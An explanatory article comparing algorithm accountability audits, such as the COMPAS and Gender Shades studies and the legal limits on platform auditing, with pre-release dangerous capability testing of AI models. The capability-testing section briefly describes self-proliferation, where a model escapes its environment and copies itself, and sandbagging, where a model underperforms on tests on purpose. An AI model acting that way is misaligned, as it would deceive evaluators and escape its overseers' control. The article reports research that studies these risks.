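# Algorithmic accountability audits and dangerous capability tests compared

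## What algorithm audits and dangerous capability tests are

An algorithm audit systematically tests an algorithmic system against a stated expectation, such as equal treatment of men and women, usually to hold somebody to account. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Algorithm audits descend from research on racial discrimination in American housing and hiring. Together with the research on documentation and social context that developed around them, they form an accountability tradition. Capability tests, which form a separate capability-testing tradition, became prominent in 2023, when researchers at AI laboratories and safety organisations wanted to find out before release whether a powerful model could contribute to a catastrophe.

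### Matched applicants

In the 1950s, civic groups in the United States began sending pairs of people, one Black and one white, to enquire about the same home. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) describes how the organisers gave both testers similar incomes and housing needs, so that race was the only difference an agent could readily see. Straight after the visit, each tester separately wrote down how the agent had behaved. People called these exercises audits. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national one, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, and found widespread discrimination against Black homeseekers.

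A single pair of visits proves little, since the flat may have gone to somebody else between them. Researchers therefore report a gross measure and a net measure. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the white tester did better. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the minority tester did better, on the assumption that those reversals are mostly luck and that luck favors white testers about as often. HUD's researchers checked this assumption in their 2000 study by adding a third visit, so that two testers of the same race saw the same agent. Agents treated those two differently often enough to suggest that most or all of the reversals were random.

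Tests for research soon needed a different design from tests for lawsuits, because a study requires a representative sample and identical procedures, while a court looks for one well-documented encounter. In recent HUD studies, the research organisation gave HUD its individual results on the understanding that nobody would use them as evidence against a particular landlord, though HUD could use them to decide where to test next.

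Tests for hiring discrimination also began with actors, who went to interviews. But even carefully matched actors differed in more than race, and they knew the purpose of the study. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used invented résumés instead. They sent 4,870 in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent, a rate 50 percent higher for white names. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67. Auditors of hiring software would now call this an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

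Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. This is about as clean as evidence of discrimination gets, but it covers only callbacks, which are a small part of hiring. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, cite a review of over 100 hiring audits. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback.

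Matched pairs also cannot detect what American lawyers call adverse impact. Suppose an employer applies one rule to everybody, and the rule screens out far more Black applicants than white ones without any business need. Both members of a matched pair will get the same answer. A National Research Council appendix, *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (2002), states that paired tests miss this kind of discrimination. The gap matters a good deal for software, which applies one rule to everybody by construction. It is one reason many algorithm auditors compare results across whole groups instead of relying on matched pairs alone.

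### From landlords to platforms

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing online platforms as HUD had audited landlords. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the sorting rules to put American's own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 the regulator made the company disclose its sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

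Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for a modern platform. Nobody will find a line of code that reads "discriminate here", and what a large system does depends on the data as much as on the code. So the researcher has to feed it inputs and watch what comes out. They sketched five designs:

1. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself and examine it.
2. In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users tell researchers what they did on the platform and what it showed them.
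3. In a scraping audit, a researcher's program sends the platform a long series of queries and records the answers.
4. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users whose profiles differ in the trait under study.
5. In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer humans take the place of those programs.

The sock puppet audit most closely resembles the matched résumé study. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) later brought the method back to housing in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, building online profiles for particular demographic groups. User audits and scraping audits don't use random assignment, so a researcher who finds a gap with either will struggle to identify its cause. Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because the other ways of testing a platform carried legal risks.

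The move online also changed whom audits target. The old housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. One search engine may hold nearly a whole national market, so auditing search engines in practice means auditing one company, which is likely to fight back. Sandvig and colleagues compared the work to investigative reporting. Job tests have since grown large enough to single out companies too. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms and identified 23 of them as discriminating against Black applicants, with a false discovery rate of 5 percent.

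### Tests of what a model could do

Dangerous capability testing is concerned with harm that has not happened yet. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), whose 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, sets out the programme. It defines extreme harm as damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political upheaval. Such harm could come from misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person uses the model's capabilities for terrorism or cyberattacks. In misalignment, the model itself applies its capabilities in ways that nobody intended. The extreme case is loss of control, where people can no longer correct the system or shut it down.

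Researchers already had tests for gender and racial bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few tests covered harm on this scale. Shevlane and colleagues called for two new kinds: dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to do it. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons, building other AI systems, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its environment, earns money and runs further copies of itself or other systems. Some early work on such evaluations was already under way, including tests on GPT-4 before its release.

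Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Unlike a housing audit, then, the test examines the model alone and leaves out who will use it and where. This is sensible, because testers can't wait for a harm like a pandemic to happen before measuring the risk. But it limits what the tests cover, and Shevlane and colleagues explicitly exclude risks that depend heavily on how a system interacts with social and economic forces, as well as harm from models doing important jobs badly. Much of what accountability researchers study falls into one of these two categories.

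A tester begins with a threat model, which describes how a given harm would unfold and where an AI model's help would make the difference. The tester uses it to derive proxy tasks that are safe to run, such as breaking into a practice network. The next step is elicitation, in which the tester tries to bring out the most the model can do through better prompts, extra tools or further training. The tester then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer or the law requires stronger safeguards. When the concern is that the model could help people cause harm, testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at the task with the model than with the other resources they already have.

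If the model fails the proxy tasks, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do the corresponding harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. A discrimination audit produces evidence of a problem when it finds a gap in callbacks, but the decision to release a model often rests on a capability test that found nothing. A tester can find nothing by not trying very hard. The model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found evidence for concern about sandbagging, and also found that many evaluations never clearly define the property they are meant to measure. Gekker, Segal and colleagues wrote in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) that the field had yet to agree on what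 a good evaluation is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

### Words that both sides use

People often use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, a practice Bogen (2025) complains about in *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. An evaluation is any measurement of a system's properties. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, define an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour, as part of a larger process of accountability. A capability evaluation can therefore be part of an audit, but a benchmark score is not an audit if nobody has to answer for it.

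Red-teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. Bogen points out that it serves two aims, which call for different people. An organisation needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their own methods if it wants to discover harms nobody has thought of, but specialists and a fixed protocol if it wants to find out whether a particular safeguard works.

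Who does the testing matters as much as what they do. In Hartmann and colleagues' scheme, the developer carries out a first-party audit, a contractor of the developer carries out a second-party audit, and someone with no contract with the developer, such as a journalist, academic or regulator, carries out a third-party audit. Not everyone uses the terms this way, which can mislead readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for independent assessors of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and calls for giving those assessors deep access to company secrets. Developers usually grant such access by private contract, which makes the assessor a second party by Hartmann and colleagues' definition, however independent its judgement.

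Audits and tests also vary in how much access the tester has. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the levels of access with terms borrowed from software security. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability a language model gives to each possible next word fragment. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activations, and lets the tester train it further to check for dormant dangerous skills. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and notes that AI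 systems are unusually well suited to it because a tester can query them repeatedly, which is not possible with a human recruiter.

The last term, sociotechnical evaluation, means evaluating a system together with the people, organisations and setting in which it is used. Vecchione and colleagues give an example of why this is useful. Some police departments have run artists' sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes through face recognition software. A laboratory test of the software's accuracy on clear photographs, however precise, would not reveal this practice.

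### Side by side

| | Accountability tradition | Capability-testing tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A deployed system | A model |
| Question | Who is harmed? | What could it do? |
| Usual moment | After release | Before release |
| Yardstick | A disparity between groups | A capability threshold |
| Usual tester | Academics, journalists, civil society groups | The developer, its contractors, government institutes |
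| Usual audience | The public, courts, regulators | The developer's decision-makers, governments |

Every row of the table is a simplification. Hartmann and colleagues' definition of an audit covers tests before deployment as well as after, and companies have run internal audits for bias before launch. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to continue after release, because users find applications that no tester foresaw. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to examine addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm as well as cyberattacks and stolen model weights, and that scope fits neither column.

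Some researchers also work in both fields, although studies of co-authorship find two largely separate communities. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, co-wrote both the 2023 paper on extreme risks and Casper and colleagues' paper on access. The access paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a main venue of the accountability tradition, and several of its authors were from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both literatures, including audits of commercial face analysis and the laboratories' frontier safety frameworks.

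## Outsider audits of the COMPAS risk scores and commercial face analysis

Two early audits did much to make algorithmic discrimination a public issue in the United States. In May 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an audit of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. No company commissioned either audit, and both teams named the companies in their published results.

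### The Broward County records

Northpointe, which later traded as equivant, sells COMPAS to courts, prisons and jails. In Broward County, Florida, jail staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, and judges saw the score when they decided whom to release before trial. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The questionnaire had 137 items, none of them about race. The company kept its calculation secret, so outsiders could not tell which answers counted. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study, equivant wrote that most of the items play no part in the risk score.

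The reporters could get the scores because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the sheriff's office provided scores for all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75 percent. Following Northpointe's guide to what the score predicts, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and they had two years of records for 7,214 people. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

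| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated medium or high among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share rated low among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share who reoffended among those rated medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

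Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high COMPAS score. Some critics thought it unfair to group medium scores with high ones. When the reporters counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

*Machine Bias* also compared individual defendants. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who took a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions who shoplifted tools, scored 3 and later went to prison for a burglary. Unlike the matched testers in the housing studies, the people in these pairs were chosen afterwards and differed in much besides race, so the pairs illustrate the finding but add no evidence for it. The reporters also used a regression to separate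 race from age, sex, criminal history, charge and later reoffending, and found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than randomly assigning names to résumés would give, because a regression can only adjust for what the analyst has recorded and modelled correctly, and the COMPAS formula was secret.

### Why both sides could be right

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of racial bias outright, on the strength of the company's own analysis of the same data. Northpointe's case rested on the last row of the table. Of the people whom COMPAS rated medium or high, about six in ten reoffended, whether they were Black or white. A rating therefore meant much the same thing for either group. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. A separate group of academics defended COMPAS with a related test, calibration, which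 requires each individual score from 1 to 10 to carry the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were describing one arithmetical fact. Take a group in which a share p reoffends. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, so the score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

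FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 350 of them, and because 40 percent of its flags are wrong, it also flags about 233 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 47 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them and 140 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 20 percent. The score is equally reliable in both groups by the first two measures, but people in the first group who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

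The Broward figures fit the same equation. For Black defendants, the three terms are about 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to 0.45. For white defendants, they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 0.23. The conflict would disappear if both groups had the same base rate, or if flags were never wrong. COMPAS was far from meeting the second condition. It ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants correctly about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

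Other researchers had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* counts four groups working independently, whose members included Jon Kleinberg, Manish Raghavan and Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the résumé study. "Inevitable" is a little strong, since people can still choose which of the two standards to meet, even though they can't meet both at once.

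### Choosing a yardstick

Corbett-Davies (2016), writing with colleagues in the *Washington Post*, called the disagreement fundamentally "a subtle ethical question". A judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and predictive parity ensures that the answer doesn't depend on race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper proposing equal error rates as the standard, told ProPublica that without them one group bears the burden of the algorithm's uncertainty.

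Chouldechova estimated the effect of unequal false positive rates by imagining a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone the score flags as high risk. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants would equal the extra term multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If the extra term were a year, the Broward figures imply that Black defendants who don't reoffend would get sentences about 78 days longer on average. Where officials use a high score to send people to treatment or support, though, the same gap might count as an advantage. The harm depends on how officials use the score, which is one reason Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

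Equalizing error rates also has drawbacks. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false positive rate for Black defendants as it has for white defendants, it would miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. Chouldechova found a less drastic way to balance the errors by interpreting the scores differently for the two groups. This raised the share of flags that were correct from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants and left it at 59 percent for white defendants. But, as Chouldechova told ProPublica, "You would have to treat people differently," and two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

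These calculations cannot correct flaws in the data. Chouldechova points out that arrest records are a poor substitute for records of crimes. In 2015, American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and both sides of the dispute were measuring against a biased record. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year samples. This inflates the base rates and the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive rate, which concerns only people who did not reoffend, so the headline finding still holds.

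The audit had little effect on the use of COMPAS. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had changed nothing. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis was challenging an eight-and-a-half-year sentence from a judge who had cited a COMPAS score. Criminal Legal News' *Study indicates racial bias skews criminality risk assessment tool* reports that the state's Supreme Court mentioned the controversy in July 2016 but upheld the use of the scores, and that the US Supreme Court declined to review the case the following June. The audit most clearly influenced research. ProPublica had published its data, which statisticians and computer scientists used for years to test competing definitions of fairness.

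### A photograph of every parliamentarian

Buolamwini and Gebru had an easier standard to apply, because nobody argues that a program should misread women's faces more often than men's, and there is no base rate of reoffending to dispute. Their difficulty was finding suitable photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of a US government benchmark designed for geographic variety and 86.2 percent of another existing test set. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the government benchmark, so a product could do badly on them and still have an excellent average score.

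So Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for women's representation, and their governments had put the pictures online under permissive licences. The researchers sorted the faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and people who call themselves Black have many shades of skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk, and a surgical dermatologist assigned the final labels. They then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that a one-point error usually wouldn't change a face's group.

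In April and May 2017 they tested face analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Each company sold its service through an application programming interface (API), which lets a software developer send a picture and receive a label. The auditors used the services as ordinary customers would, which spared them some of the legal risk of auditing a website in breach of its terms of service. They were not complete outsiders, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time of publication.

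| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Reporting accuracy separately by sex and by skin type would have hidden much of the disparity. Face++ was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men, so almost all its errors on darker-skinned people were on women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the photographs but 61 to 72 percent of the errors, depending on the product. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to report accuracy by subgroup routinely, and model cards, a standard form for documenting a model, soon included space for such figures.

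To check whether better photographs of European members explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product still misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women there and made no mistakes on anyone else. Only 27 of the South African members were lighter women, so a perfect score on them could conceal a true error rate of around 10 percent, but that is still well below 23.8 percent. This check doesn't show what caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru note that skin color may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

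### Naming the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw typically warns the vendor before telling the public. In December 2017 they sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. Naming three competitors at once also gave each company a reason to worry that the others would fix the problem first.

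In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate on darker women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 percent for Face++, and from 34.7 to 17.0 percent for IBM. Overall accuracy also rose, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making the products worse for lighter men.

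Raji and Buolamwini added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent, while neither misclassified any lighter men. The two companies' error rates in 2018 resembled those of the named companies in 2017.

How IBM and Microsoft responded is better evidence of the audit's effect than a comparison of the three named companies with Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, and Buolamwini and Gebru had not picked their three companies at random. IBM released its new version 66 days after the warning, and Microsoft followed in about six months. Both cited the audit when they announced the changes, and the gains were largest for the group that the audit had singled out. The audit very likely caused at least the timing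 and direction of their work. Face++ made the largest improvement but said the least in public, at least in English, so the evidence that the audit prompted it is mostly the timing. Awareness alone did not fix the problem at Kairos, whose chief executive had responded publicly and sympathetically to *Gender Shades* but whose product still failed on more than a fifth of darker women.

A retest on the same pictures also can't rule out that a company tuned its product to similar pictures. The auditors had not released their photo set, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. Testing on a second balanced set from another source would have shown whether a company had done this.

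### Amazon's objections

Raji and Buolamwini had included Amazon's face software, Rekognition, because the company was marketing it to police forces. Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), responded in January 2019 with *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood argued mainly that the audit had tested the wrong feature. Guessing somebody's sex is facial analysis, which assigns general attributes to a picture. Police use facial recognition, which compares one face with others to find a match, and AWS had built the two features with different technology and data. Buolamwini answered, in WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*, that a company with one biased face product probably has others and should check everything it sells that analyses human faces.

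Wood was right that an error rate for one task is not an error rate for another, but Buolamwini's suspicion proved reasonable for the industry. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, which Wood had said could not be downloaded for testing outside AWS, so the NIST results do not show whether Rekognition had the same disparity.

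Wood also complained that the auditors had not disclosed a confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each result a confidence score, and AWS advised police to act only on matches scoring 99 percent or above. The choice of threshold can change the measured error rate. IBM had repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the new version of its software and announced an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 percent. IBM had counted only results with at least 99 percent confidence, while the auditors had accepted whichever label scored higher, as a customer without a threshold would. A strict threshold discards doubtful results, and IBM's software had produced its lowest confidence scores for darker women, so a low error rate above the threshold may partly mean that the software classifies fewer of them.

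Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* quotes the Washington County sheriff's office, which used Rekognition: "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

Wood also questioned the evidence, saying that AWS had updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the retest, and could not reproduce the results. He said the company's own test of more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy. The point about the update is fair, since any audit can cover only the version on sale at the time, but police could have bought that older version too. The internal test is hard to weigh because AWS published no error rates for it and sorted people by ethnicity. Buolamwini and Gebru had avoided doing so because a broad ethnic category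 can hide the darkest faces.

In April 2019 at least 25 prominent researchers signed a letter asking Amazon to stop selling its facial-recognition technology to police (Metz and Singer, *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*). The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* adds that they accused Wood and another Amazon executive, Michael Punke, of misrepresenting the technical details of the audit. That June, Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that she had experienced corporate hostility.

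### The halts of 2020

In June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its API. The same month, Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of its face recognition, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its products until Congress passed a law to regulate the technology.

The protests probably explain the timing, since *Gender Shades* was more than two years old by then and Amazon had spent much of that time defending its sales. But the audits did shape what the companies felt pressure to do. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and then-Senator Kamala Harris had all cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use of face recognition, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already restricted the technology. When the protests came, campaigners had a specific demand and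 published numbers to support it. The audits seem to deserve some credit for the halts, but much less than for the 2018 software updates.

The halts also went well beyond what the audits had measured. Better accuracy on darker-skinned women does not make it acceptable to track people at a protest, and Buolamwini argued in the dispute with Amazon that even highly accurate face recognition invites abuse. Fixing the error rates could also cause harm. After the audit, IBM assembled a more varied collection of a million faces from photos that people had shared on Flickr without agreeing to their use in face recognition. Anyone who tested only the finished product's accuracy would see progress and miss this lack of consent.

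### Out of the auditors' sight

Both audits found disparities using inputs, outputs and public records, but neither could trace them to a cause inside the software. Microsoft and IBM credited better training data for their improvement, but no outsider could check which data they had added or what else they had changed. The audits also depended on access. ProPublica's reporters needed a public agency with years of scores on file, and Buolamwini and Gebru needed a product that anyone could buy. Outsiders have neither when a model is still inside a laboratory, so they cannot test it and the threat of bad publicity has little force.

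The auditors also could not see how people used the scores. The Broward comparison treats every score as if it had the same influence, but John Hurley, the judge who handled most of the county's pretrial hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. In Wisconsin, Judge James Babler saw Paul Zilly's scores, overturned his plea deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. At a later hearing, Northpointe's founder testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the software.

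## Legal obstacles to auditing online platforms

A social network is harder to audit from outside than COMPAS or a face analysis product, because it shows every user something different and only the company can see what all of them are shown. Most platforms' terms of service forbid fake accounts and unapproved scraping. A company that catches an auditor breaking these terms can close the auditor's accounts or sue. Some auditors rely instead on a data feed from the company, which the company can usually withdraw at any time. For years American researchers also had to worry about prosecution, because the government could argue that breaking a website's terms was a federal crime.

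### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". If a website's terms decide what counts as authorised, anyone who breaks them risks prosecution. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged this reading in June 2016, arguing that it would probably make everyone a criminal and that testing for discrimination sometimes requires breaking the terms (ACLU of DC, *Sandvig v. Barr*, 2016). The lead plaintiff, Christian Sandvig, was first author on *Auditing Algorithms*.

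The plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Sessions* wanted to run a version of paired testing online. Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios were studying whether real estate websites show different things to people of different races. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson planned to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites and see how the sites' algorithms ranked the candidates. In his 2018 opinion, Judge John Bates found that most of these plans, including scraping data from the sites, fell outside the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He thought the fake accounts might still be a crime and let that part of the case continue.

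In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided that creating fake accounts in violation of a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Schneier's summary in *Clarifying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2020), Bates reasoned that most users don't know what they have agreed to, because terms of service are long and change often, and many websites only link to them somewhere on the page. He thought it unreasonable to attach criminal penalties to such rules.

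The researchers won, but the decision gave them limited protection. Because Bates read the statute narrowly, he never had to decide whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research. ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that courts elsewhere did not have to follow him. The consultancy DisputeSoft notes that website owners could still sue people who break their terms.

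The Supreme Court considered the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, but not for that purpose. The case did not involve research, but the ACLU (2020) filed a brief asking the justices to consider how a broad reading of the law would affect people who test websites for discrimination. In June 2021 the Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. The majority held that a person "exceeds authorized access" by entering files or databases that are off limits to him, and that his motive for using the parts open to him doesn't matter.

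The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in Van Buren v. United States was good news for most auditors, since a website that lets anybody register has left access open. But the majority said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether a written rule can restrict access or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. A platform can therefore still argue that its terms bar auditors. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges solely for violating a website's terms. A later administration could reverse that policy, and it does not affect private lawsuits.

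The company hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public pages probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. By then researchers faced little risk of prison, but a lawsuit for breach of contract could still ruin a research group financially.

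### Facebook and the volunteers

Crowdsourced audits had seemed legally safer, but two projects that relied on volunteers ended in the summer of 2021, both after Facebook objected.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the Ad Observatory at New York University. Facebook already published an archive of political advertisements, but it did not show in detail how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Thousands of volunteers installed the project's browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them each one. This let the researchers study the targeting and look for political advertisements missing from the archive. In October 2020, weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook demanded that they stop. They carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the archive's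 data feed and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts.

Facebook's main justification was privacy, and it had an earlier scandal in mind. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz. About 270,000 people took it, but Facebook at the time allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends, so Kogan obtained data on as many as 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion for privacy violations and ordered it to supervise outsiders' use of its data more strictly.

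Facebook cited this order when it shut the NYU accounts. Two days later Samuel Levine, the acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the order had not forced it to act, but still objected that the extension collected information about advertisers who had not agreed to take part. This privacy argument was weak. The researchers replied that people who pay to publish a political advertisement have made it public, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect posts by volunteers' friends.

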